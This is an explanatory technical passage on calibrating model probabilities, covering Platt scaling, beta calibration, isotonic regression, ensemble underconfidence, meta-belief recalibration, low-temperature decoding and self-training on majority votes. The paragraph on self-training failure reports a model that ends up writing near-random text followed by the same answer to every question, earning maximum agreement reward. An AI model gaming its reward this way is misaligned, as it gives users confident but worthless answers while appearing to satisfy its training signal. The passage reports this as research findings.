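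Even new cases can mislead if they are only the ones that have already resolved. A question about whether a law will pass by the end of 2027 can resolve early if the answer is yes, but it can't resolve as no until the deadline. A developer who uses every question resolved so far will therefore have too many yes answers. It is safer to use a whole batch of questions whose deadlines have passed, though this can mean a long wait. In each of the two ForecastBench batches that Murphy used, only about 100 of 250 market questions had resolved after five months. Medical records have a similar problem, since doctors mostly biopsy lesions that already look suspicious.

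The next step is a reliability plot, which groups calibration cases with similar model outputs and compares each group's average output with how often the event happened. If the model is too cautious, events happen less often than its low outputs imply and more often than its high outputs imply. The groups need to be fairly large, because among 20 cases that each have a 70% chance, the observed frequency typically differs from 70% by about ten points through luck alone.

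Then fit the line

corrected log odds = a × (log odds of the output) + b,

choosing the slope a and intercept b that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. This is Platt scaling on the log-odds scale. A slope above 1 sharpens the outputs and a slope below 1 softens them.

For any slope a other than 1, the intercept b determines which probability the line leaves unchanged, namely the one whose log odds are b/(1 − a). A slope above 1 pushes every other probability away from that one. For example, sharpening away from a base rate of 10% with a slope of 1.5 requires an intercept of 1.10. Without an intercept, the unchanged probability is always 50%, which does little harm only if the base rate is close to 50%.

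The final step is to apply the fitted line, unchanged, to the test set and compare the scores of the corrected and uncorrected outputs on the same cases. Using the same cases matters because some questions are much harder than others. When Murphy analysed twelve versions of his forecasting system, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between versions accounted for less than 3%.

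### A worked example

Suppose a model has forecast 400 cases whose outcomes are now known. It gave 300 of them a 10% chance, and 12 of those events (4%) happened. It gave the other 100 a 40% chance, and 60 of those happened. The average output was 17.5% and the overall frequency was 18%, so the model looks accurate on average, but its outputs are too close together.

| Model's output | Log odds of output | Observed frequency | Log odds of frequency |
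|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.197 | 4% | −3.178 |
| 40% | −0.405 | 60% | 0.405 |

With only two distinct outputs, the best line passes exactly through both observed frequencies, so it can be found by hand:

a = (0.405 + 3.178) / (2.197 − 0.405) = 3.583 / 1.792 = 2.0

b = 0.405 + 2 × 0.405 = 1.22

The correction turns 10% into 4% and 40% into 60%, and leaves 23% unchanged. The slope has a standard error of about 0.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. With only 40 cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.8 to 3.2, so the developer could not rule out that the model needs no sharpening.

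Now suppose the model gives the same outputs on 400 new cases. This time, 15 of the 300 events forecast at 10% happen, as do 56 of the 100 forecast at 40%.

| Correction | Brier score, calibration cases | Brier score, new cases | Log loss, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1015 | 0.1055 | 0.346 |
| Slope and intercept | 0.0888 | 0.0977 | 0.322 |
| Slope only | 0.1021 | 0.1062 | 0.339 |

About three fifths of the improvement in Brier score carries over to the new cases. Without an intercept, the best slope is 1.3, which improves the 10% forecasts but lowers the 40% forecasts to 37%, although more than half of those events happen. Overall, this slope-only correction gives a slightly better log loss but a worse Brier score than no correction.

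Even with 400 new cases, the improvement of 0.0078 has a standard error of 0.0051, so luck could explain it. Fitting a fresh line to the new cases is a more sensitive check. The slope would be 1 if the outputs were exactly as confident as they should be. The slope for the uncorrected outputs is 1.78, with a standard error of 0.19, which is strong evidence that they were too cautious. The slope for the corrected outputs is 0.89, with a standard error of 0.09, so the correction may have gone slightly too far, but luck could also explain that difference.

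### Which curve to fit

A straight line on the log-odds scale stretches high and low outputs by the same factor. *Beta calibration* allows a different factor at each end:

corrected log odds = a × log p − b × log(1 − p) + c.

The number a mostly affects low probabilities, and b mostly affects high ones. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, an output of 10% falls to 1%, while 90% falls only to 89%. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling on the log odds. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) fits all three numbers.

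*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher output should never get a lower corrected probability. It sorts the calibration cases by output and replaces each output with an observed frequency, merging neighbouring groups whenever their frequencies are out of order. It can fit almost any shape, including shapes that arise by chance. If the ten highest outputs in the calibration set all belong to events that happened, it assigns 100% to similar cases in future, and the log loss becomes infinite if even one of those events doesn't happen. None of these three methods can correct a model's wrong ranking of cases if it preserves the order of the outputs.

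*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) explains that Platt scaling needs less data but is biased if its assumed curve is wrong, while isotonic regression overfits small calibration sets. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) tested both methods on the outputs of boosted decision trees, using eight problems and between 32 and 8,192 calibration cases. Platt scaling outperformed isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases. Which method does better depends on the model and the data, though. In *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which estimates how well image classifiers recognise rare categories, isotonic regression outperformed Platt scaling with only tens of labelled examples.

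Fitting a slope and an intercept is a sensible default for a few hundred cases. Beta calibration, which adds a parameter, is worth using if the reliability plot shows underconfidence at only one end. Isotonic regression is worth using if there are thousands of cases and the plot bends in a way that neither formula can fit. Cross-validation within the calibration set can settle close choices between these methods without using the test set.

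Software for Platt scaling often applies the slope and intercept to the raw probability instead of its log odds. This version changes outputs that are already calibrated, because no slope and intercept can reproduce them exactly. *From Uncertainty to Precision* cites this as a reason to prefer beta calibration to Platt scaling, but the objection doesn't apply on the log-odds scale, where a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every output unchanged.

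The difference matters when developers train on an altered mix of cases. To help a model learn about rare events, they often discard most of the cases without the event. Keeping one in ten of those multiplies the odds of the event by ten, so a true probability of 10% becomes 53%. On the log-odds scale, this adds 2.3 for every case, and an intercept of −2.3 undoes it. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that a line fitted to the raw probabilities can't properly correct even a perfect model in this situation. The failure is easy to miss because the uncorrected outputs are so inflated that even a poor correction improves them.

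### How a test can flatter the correction

Forecasting datasets often contain several forecasts for the same question. In Murphy's test, 200 questions about statistics such as share prices produced 591 outcomes, because each question covered several future dates. For his calibration experiments, he left out one record at a time and fitted the correction to the rest. He points out that the remaining records could include other dates for the same question, so the results may be too optimistic. Leaving out all the records for a question together avoids this problem.

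Repetition also makes results look more certain than they are. If a question's outcomes were always identical, 591 outcomes from 200 questions would contain no more information than one outcome per question, and the correct confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats all 591 as independent. Resampling whole questions when calculating the interval corrects for this.

A correction that passes a fair test can still fail later if the questions change. The line in the worked example has a fixed point of 23%, which suits questions where about a fifth of the events happen. If the developer applies it to a source where 60% of events happen, an output of 40% is evidence against the event, but the line raises it to 60%. A line with the same slope and a fixed point of 60% would lower it to 23%.

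Mixing sources can also distort the slope. If a model's outputs are around 30% for a source where 10% of events happen and around 60% for another where 80% happen, a single line through both has a slope of about 2.9, even if the model needs no sharpening within either source. Real sources can differ this much. In Murphy's data, the base rate ranged from 0% for questions about tenfold spikes in armed conflict to 99% for questions about swimming world records.

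He therefore tried a shared slope with a separate intercept for each source, and penalised large differences between the intercepts. For Kimi K2.5 forecasting without a crowd's estimate, this improved the Brier Index by 1.80 points, compared with 1.48 for ordinary Platt scaling. The penalty is important for sources with few questions. One source contributed only ten, none of which happened, and without the penalty its intercept would have pushed all forecasts for that source toward zero.

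The other common mistake is to test a correction on the same cases used to choose it. If the outputs are already calibrated, then in large samples each fitted parameter improves the log loss on the n cases used for fitting by an average of 1/(2n), and worsens it on new cases by the same amount. Fitting a slope and intercept to 100 calibrated forecasts will therefore appear to improve the log loss by about 0.01 on average, but will make it about 0.01 worse on new forecasts. Trying several averaging rules, reference points and curves makes the apparent gain larger. An analyst who tries twenty versions on the test set and reports the best has used the test set for calibration, and needs new questions to test whether the correction works.

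### What a wrong correction costs

The Brier score treats excessive confidence and excessive caution alike. If the right probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² in either direction. Log loss penalises confidence more heavily near 0% and 100%. Its expected penalty is the KL divergence,

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

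| Right probability | Forecast | Brier penalty | Log-loss penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.0100 | 0.023 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.022 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.0098 | 0.367 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.0098 | 0.100 |

Near the middle of the probability scale, the direction of the error hardly matters. But forecasting 99% when 90% is right adds twice as much log loss as forecasting 90% when 99% is right, and the ratio grows as the higher forecast approaches certainty.

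Uncertainty about the slope is a reason to sharpen extreme outputs less. Suppose the output is 91%, and the right slope is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The right probability is then equally likely to be 91% or 99%, and the best forecast under both scores is the average, 95%. That corresponds to a slope of about 1.3, which is lower than the average slope of 1.5.

A cap on the final probabilities limits the damage from a confident mistake. Murphy's system restricts its agents' submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so the log loss on a wrong forecast is at most 3.9 nats, compared with 6.9 for a wrong forecast of 99.9%. A developer who wants a cap has to apply it after the correction, because a correction with a slope of 2 would turn a capped 98% into 99.96%.

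Neither score measures the consequences of acting on a forecast. If a hospital operates whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 10%, raising a patient's forecast from 60% to 80% doesn't affect the decision, but lowering it from 12% to 8% cancels the operation. A developer who knows the threshold should check calibration near it, though even a large test set may have few cases there.

### Averaged neural networks

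Averaging neural networks produces the same caution. In a *deep ensemble*, researchers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average the copies' probabilities. This often improves calibration, but Rahaman and Thiery showed that it does so only because the caution from averaging offsets the overconfidence that single networks tend to have. Many researchers had taken the improvement to be a general benefit of ensembles.

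The networks were trained to sort photographs into 100 categories. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

| Networks | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.78 |
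| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.86 |
| Average, then calibrated | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.77 |

Calibrating each network before averaging gave the worst calibration of the five. The average was still more accurate than a single network and had a lower log loss, but its confidence was far too low. Calibrating the average itself with temperature scaling brought the calibration error down to 3.4 points. In all the experiments, the best temperature for the average was below 1, meaning that the average needed sharpening.

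*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) explains why the gap has to appear. Each network gives its own top answer at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top answer, so the ensemble's confidence in its top answer can't exceed the networks' average confidence in theirs. If the networks are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so the ensemble must be underconfident by at least the amount that averaging improves accuracy. With an average accuracy of about 71%, as in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, an ensemble that is right 78% of the time must be underconfident by at least seven points.

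Rahaman and Thiery give an exact formula for yes-or-no questions. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is the mean of p(1 − p) over her forecasts. When calibrated forecasters are averaged, the averaged forecast scores better than its own probabilities imply, by twice the forecasters' mean squared distance from it. In the example with two coin flips, the averaged forecast's probabilities imply a score of 7/36, but its actual score is 5/36. The difference is 2/36, which is twice the forecasters' mean squared distance of 1/36.

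Wu and Gales also show that comparing the average probability for a category with how often that category occurs can't detect the problem. If the two match for each network, they also match for the ensemble. The model in the worked example likewise had the right average output but needed a slope of 2. Wu and Gales also fitted six temperatures, one for each range of confidence, using 5,000 held-out images. Compared with a single temperature, this reduced the calibration error of one kind of network from 1.8 to 1.2 points but raised another's from 1.6 to 1.7.

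More recent work also supports calibrating the ensemble as a whole, though the benefits are smaller. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared a separate temperature for each network with a single temperature chosen to suit the average. The table gives the ensemble's calibration error in percentage points when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

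| Task | No correction | Separate temperatures | One temperature chosen for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Chemical compounds | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Forest types | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| News articles | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Choosing the temperature for the average was never worse than calibrating the networks separately. But it helped noticeably only on the photographs and made calibration worse on the chemical compounds, so the result still needs to be compared with the uncorrected average. When the calibration set had only 100 photographs, some runs produced temperatures so far off that the ensemble's average log loss rose from 0.13 to 1.05. This did not happen with 250 photographs.

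Developers can also avoid the need for a correction by stopping training when the ensemble's loss is lowest, instead of stopping each network at its own best point. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the networks then trained for longer and were generally worse calibrated individually, but their average was more accurate and usually better calibrated. Temperature scaling afterwards did not significantly improve the results further.

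Calibrating each supervisor separately therefore does not protect a model trained on their averaged labels against underconfidence. The correction has to suit the model's own outputs.

### When nobody knows the outcomes

Many developers have labels but no outcomes, or must wait years for outcomes. They can still learn something from how much the supervisors disagree, from how each supervisor expects the others to judge, or from a few carefully checked cases.

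#### Reading the spread of the forecasts

If the supervisors are calibrated, Rahaman and Thiery's formula uses their disagreement to measure how underconfident their average is. Like Satopää and colleagues' partial-information rule, it treats disagreement as a sign that supervisors know different things.

Murphy made the opposite assumption when he combined several runs of the same model. In his formula, each run's log odds equal the model's true opinion plus random noise. The combined log odds are

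α × (mean of the runs) + (1 − α) × (prior), with α = Kτ²/(Kτ² + σ²),

where K is the number of runs, σ² is the variance between runs on the question, τ² is the variance of true opinions around the prior, and the prior comes from a market price or a base rate. More disagreement means a smaller α and a forecast closer to the prior. If five runs average 70%, the prior is 50% and σ equals τ, then α is 5/6 and the forecast falls to 67%. A rule that reads the same disagreement as separate knowledge would raise it.

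The forecasts can't show which assumption is right, and shared error undermines both. Supervisors who make the same mistake agree with one another. The first kind of rule treats their agreement as shared knowledge, and Murphy's rule estimates little noise, so both leave the average almost unchanged and give no sign that it should be lowered.

#### Asking supervisors to predict one another

People who know something uncommon often realize that most others don't know it. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy used this to find correct answers even when most of a crowd is wrong. In their *surprisingly popular* method, they ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

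For example, people might on average give a 65% chance that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but expect others to give 75%. "No" is then more popular than expected, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. This happens because people who know about Harrisburg realise that many others will say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement. The method gives an answer without a probability, and it relies on people who think they have special knowledge usually being right.

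In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2022) use the same two questions to choose the reference point for sharpening. A *meta-belief* is a forecaster's estimate of the others' average forecast. They assume that all forecasters start with the same prior, which may be far from one half, and that each then receives some private information.

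Suppose the common prior for a statement is 70%. If the statement is true, private information moves the average forecast a fifth of the way to certainty, to 76%. If it is false, the average moves a fifth of the way to 0%, which is 56%. A forecaster whose own probability is P therefore expects the others to average

0.76 × P + 0.56 × (1 − P) = 0.56 + 0.2 × P.

A forecaster at 90% expects others to be at 74%, and one at 30% expects them to be at 62%. Only a forecaster at 70% expects the others to agree with her. The analyst can therefore fit a straight line relating people's meta-beliefs to their own forecasts, and find the point where the two are equal. Here that point is 0.56/(1 − 0.2) = 70%, which recovers the prior without using any outcomes.

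The prior can change the direction of the correction. When the statement is false, the average is still above one half, at 56%, so multiplying its log odds by 3 raises it to 67%. With a prior of 70%, tripling the average's distance from the prior in log odds lowers it to 27%.

Peker and Wilkening tested this on 910 sets of forecasts, most of them about scientific statements and the rest about state capitals, art prices and American football. People tended to believe what they read, and 263 of the 473 false statements had an average forecast above 50%. Sharpening from one half would have made those errors worse. Sharpening from the estimated prior would have done so for only 40 false statements, those with an average above that prior. On the 437 true statements, sharpening from the estimated prior did worse, moving the forecast in the wrong direction 167 times, compared with 21 for one half.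 Overall, sharpening from the estimated prior moved the forecast in the right direction for 77% of statements, compared with 69% for one half.

The method doesn't determine how strongly to sharpen. Peker and Wilkening tried four strengths and found that the larger ones gave better calibration, but they could tell only because they knew the answers. The method also assumes that information is equally strong for true and false statements, meaning that the average moves the same share of the way to certainty in both cases. The many errors on true statements suggest that this assumption often fails.

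The method fails when supervisors share an error that comes from the evidence itself. If a document misleads everyone who reads it, the average moves away from the prior in the wrong direction. No supervisor knows that the others are mistaken, so their meta-beliefs don't reveal the error, and sharpening moves the average even further in the wrong direction.

The prior is also harder to estimate when the forecasts come from language models that closely resemble one another. A model will probably expect its copies to answer as it does, so the fitted line almost coincides with the line where forecasts and meta-beliefs are equal. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.98, an error of half a percentage point in its height moves the estimated prior by 25 points. Developers also have to collect the meta-beliefs when they collect the labels, because averaged labels don't contain them.

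#### Checking a small sample

The most direct remedy is to have experts establish the truth for some cases, but a small sample rarely shows how large the correction should be. Suppose a model outputs 80% and the developer suspects that 90% is right. Among 40 such cases, she would expect 32 events if the model is calibrated and 36 if her suspicion is correct, and chance alone often produces a difference of four. With 100 cases, the expected counts would be 80 and 90, which are much easier to tell apart. If experts can check only a few dozen cases, those checks are better for testing a correction chosen on other grounds than for fitting one.

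Random selection keeps the sample representative. If the experts check half of the cases above 90% and a tenth of the rest, each checked case from the rest has to count five times as much in the fit as one above 90%. Without that weighting, the estimated base rate, and therefore the intercept, will usually be wrong.

A developer can learn a lot about shared error from a few checks by choosing items on which all the judges agree. For example, Kohli's nine language-model judges were wrong on about 9% of such items. At that rate, a check of 50 unanimous items would find four or five mistakes on average, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. A developer who finds several mistakes should not sharpen the average on the assumption that the judges' errors are independent.

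Experts can share the supervisors' errors too. Suppose a model is right on only 90% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, and the experts are fooled by half of the cases it gets wrong. Their labels will agree with the model 95% of the time, so the model will appear perfectly calibrated at that level. Experts who reread the same scan under the same instructions are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A biopsy, or a second scan six months later, gives them evidence beyond the scan that misled the original supervisors.

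## Sharpening what a model does instead of what it believes

Corrections like Platt scaling change the probabilities a model reports. Often, however, a user needs only an answer, and choosing an answer takes much less information than deciding how confident to be in it. Suppose a model assigns calibrated probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible answers. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 40% of the time. It should therefore always give the first answer, but still report a confidence of only 40%.

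Developers use a *temperature* to control how a model draws its answers. As in temperature scaling, the model raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. At 0.1, the 40–30–30 split becomes 90–5–5, so the model gives the first answer 90% of the time but is right 39% of the time. The 90% measures how consistently the model gives that answer, not how likely the answer is to be correct.

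Lowering the temperature never changes which answer the model ranks first, so a developer can do it without knowing how much information the supervisors shared. But the confidence the model should state does depend on that. If one supervisor in ten knows the answer and the rest guess at random among three options, their averaged judgments split 40–30–30 (10% + 90%/3 = 40% for the first answer), and the first answer is certainly right. If every supervisor instead read the same inconclusive document and correctly reported 40–30–30, the first answer is only 40% likely to be right.

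### Low temperature as a majority vote

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyse when a model that only imitates its supervisors can outperform all of them. They assume that a randomly chosen supervisor labels each case, that every supervisor faces the same mix of cases, and that the model fits unlimited data perfectly. The model therefore learns the average of the supervisors' distributions. They call it *transcendence* when the model's answers earn a higher average reward than the best supervisor's.

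At a temperature of 1, the model can't beat its best supervisor, because its expected reward is the average of the supervisors' expected rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Lowering the temperature can help because the model then gives the answer with the highest average probability more often. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best supervisor at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always giving its top answer.

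They then describe two situations in which the top answer is the best one. In the simpler one, a single supervisor sometimes gives the best answer and otherwise picks at random. The random picks are spread evenly over all the answers, so the best one is still the most probable, and the model outperforms its only supervisor. In the other, each specialist on a panel is always right in one field and guesses in the rest, and the test cases come from at least two fields. With five specialists, five equally common fields and ten possible answers, the right answer gets an average probability of 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/10 = 28%, and each wrong answer gets 8%. Each specialist is right on 28% of all cases, as is the model at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature near zero the model is always right.

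Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the supervisors. More exactly, it favours the answer with the highest average probability. Suppose one supervisor gives 55% to answer A and 45% to B, and another gives 55% to C and 45% to B. B is neither supervisor's favourite, so a vote among favourites would never choose it. But B averages 45%, while A and C average 27.5% each, so low-temperature sampling chooses B.

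### Chess players with different blunders

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three small language models on game records from Lichess, a free chess website. The models learned to predict the next character of a record, and never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The first trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

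At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues explain the success by how weak players lose. A weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the sound moves remain the most common, and a low temperature removes the blunders. Consistent with this explanation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

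The chess models also show that a model can be consistent without being correct. At a temperature of 0.001, a model plays practically the same move every time it is given the same position, but its moves matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23% at a temperature of 1.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety as the rating limit rose. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Many of the stronger players presumably share the same remaining weaknesses, and voting preserves shared weaknesses.

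This explanation is plausible, but three models are little evidence for it. The measure of variety also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. And players can vary because they like different openings, not only because they make different mistakes. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues gives some further support. Five artificial supervisors labeled points with independent errors, and the trained model outperformed the best of them only when the supervisors differed a lot and the temperature was low.

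### When supervisors are wrong together

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, controlled the supervisors' errors directly. They built a network of about 54,500 facts about fictional people and places, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Each simulated expert had a fixed share of the facts right. In every other fact, the researchers replaced the correct person or place with a random one of the same type. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs written from each expert's version of the facts.

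With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next word. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 give many different wrong answers, so the correct answer is the most common one.

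A model that reported this fifth as its confidence would be far too cautious, so its stated confidence needs sharpening here too. The right amount depends on how independent the errors are, as with a 4–1 vote, and on the number of experts. With five experts at 20% accuracy, two or more know a given fact 26% of the time. If wrong answers never coincide and the model breaks ties at random, its accuracy is about 34%.

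Sharpening makes a model less accurate when the most common answer is a shared misconception. Suppose 20 of the 100 experts know a country's capital and 30 believe it is the same wrong city. The model is right 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, but always wrong with greedy decoding.

Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. They divided the facts into 5,000 fields and gave each expert a different accuracy s in each field. An expert wrote down a fact with probability αs + (1 − α), so experts write in proportion to their knowledge at α = 1 and about everything equally at α = 0. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and α was high. However, the experimenters generated the errors at random, so they didn't test whether specialisation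 helps against a misconception that everyone shares.

α would have to be very high to overcome such a misconception. Suppose one expert in a hundred knows a field perfectly, and the other 99 all believe the same falsehoods about it. At α = 0.9, each of the 99 still writes down a tenth of those falsehoods, so a falsehood appears about ten times as often as the corresponding truth. The truth becomes more common only when α exceeds about 0.99.

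Specialisation also violates the assumption that made transcendence impossible at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. If both write equally about both fields, a model that imitates both is right 60% of the time, the same as either of them alone. If each instead writes 90% of the texts in their own field, the model is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time, without any sharpening.

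Neither voting nor specialisation combines two facts that different people know. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that need one fact from each of two experts. A larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. Combining the facts takes reasoning, and lowering the temperature is no substitute for that.

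### Training a model on its own majority answers

A developer can make the sharper choices permanent by training a model on the answers it gives most often. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 64 times, then used reinforcement learning to reward the answers that matched the most common one. The training used the test questions but not their correct answers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, which has easier problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

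The trained models even outperformed the original models' majority votes, which had supplied the first labels. They did so despite many wrong labels, as did the strong models that improved on weaker supervisors. One reason is that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. If the true answer is 15 and the majority answer is 12, an answer of 9 correctly receives no reward. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a run in which, at the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels but 92% of the rewards were correct.

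*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a second reason. Each training step sums the adjustments from a batch of questions, and less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question comes from that question's own adjustment. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless they push the model in a common direction. The paper compares the direction of each update with that of the update from true labels, using their cosine, which is 1 when the directions match. Flipping 20% of the true labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that long correct answers counted as wrong and short incorrect ones as right, cut it to 0.29. In all five models tested, majority labels behaved like the random flips.

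When a model's 64 answers to one question share an error, voting can't correct it. But if its errors on different questions are unrelated, they largely cancel in training, and the model may improve even on questions where its majority was wrong. Of 66 difficult problems that the original model's majority got wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems. Training on true answers still worked much better, raising majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on the model's own labels. Wilson and colleagues expect self-training to fail where the same misconception affects many questions.

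#### Why longer training makes errors confident

The early gains often disappear. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) works out what majority rewards do to a single question. If each round of training ran until it reached its best possible result, it would change the probability of the majority answer by a fixed amount in log odds:

new log odds = old log odds + 1/β,

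where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, three rounds raise a 40% answer to 93%, although the model has received no new evidence. Real training steps go only part of the way. But as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step raises its probability, He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

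More votes don't help if the most likely answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 answers is wrong 98% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate this error from random sampling error, which shrinks with more samples. They point out that without outside information, a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one. Wrong majorities are common on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

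In He and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model trained on its own majority answers initially did as well as one trained on correct answers. Later its accuracy fell, even as its answers kept becoming more consistent. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confident outputs. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong.

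*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training can fail. On one large set of problems, the model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The model eventually wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward for agreement. Wilson and colleagues' favourable measurements come from the first 20 steps, so they don't conflict with these later failures.

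A few true answers can prevent much of the damage. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small validation set with known answers to decide when to stop. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random.

### Keeping confidence separate from the answer

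Self-training can make a model overconfident even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers without any voting, and repeated this five times. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test went from 57.3% to 56.7%. But when they applied the original model's calibration to the final model, its average confidence was 4.9 points above its accuracy. Accuracy on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident also fell, from 86.7% to 80.0%.

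Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. If the answers are exact samples from the model's distribution, the expected change is zero, because each answer appears in the data about as often as the model already gives it. Sumit and colleagues trace the extra confidence to two common practices. They trained on each answer twice, and they sampled with a method that drops the least likely words. Dropping those words sharpens the distribution much as a low temperature does, and training on the resulting answers makes the model itself more confident. When they trained on exact samples and used each one only once, the uncertainty in the model's answers stayed level, although they ran this experiment a single time.

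Sumit and colleagues could largely undo the change without labels by choosing a temperature that restored the average uncertainty of the original model, which was calibrated. This worked because accuracy had hardly changed. Training like Zuo and colleagues' tripled accuracy on one test, so restoring the original uncertainty after it would probably make the model underconfident.

Another remedy is to train the answer and the confidence on different targets. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models give an answer and state their confidence in it. They rewarded answers for matching the most common answer among the samples, and stated confidence for matching the share of samples that gave the same answer. If the most common answer is 12 and 40% of samples give it, the model learns to answer 12 and report 40% confidence. The table compares this method with using the most common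 answer as the target for both, for Qwen3-4B. NQ is a set of factual questions, and calibration error is in percentage points.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 calibration error | NQ accuracy | NQ calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 73.9 | 8.6% | 85.9 |
| Majority label for answer and confidence | 26.7% | 59.5 | 10.9% | 83.6 |
| Majority label for answer, vote share for confidence | 28.3% | 6.5 | 10.6% | 15.5 |

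The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, but only the vote shares gave reasonable confidence. Vote shares can drift upwards too, because rewarding agreement makes the samples agree more, which raises the confidence targets. To slow this drift, the researchers took their targets from a stored record of earlier votes and moved it only 1% of the way towards the new votes after each pass through the data.

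Even without this drift, vote shares are a good target only if the model's answers agree about as often as they are right. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 3.5% of the time after this training, and its calibration error was still 35 points, presumably because its samples had often agreed on a wrong answer.
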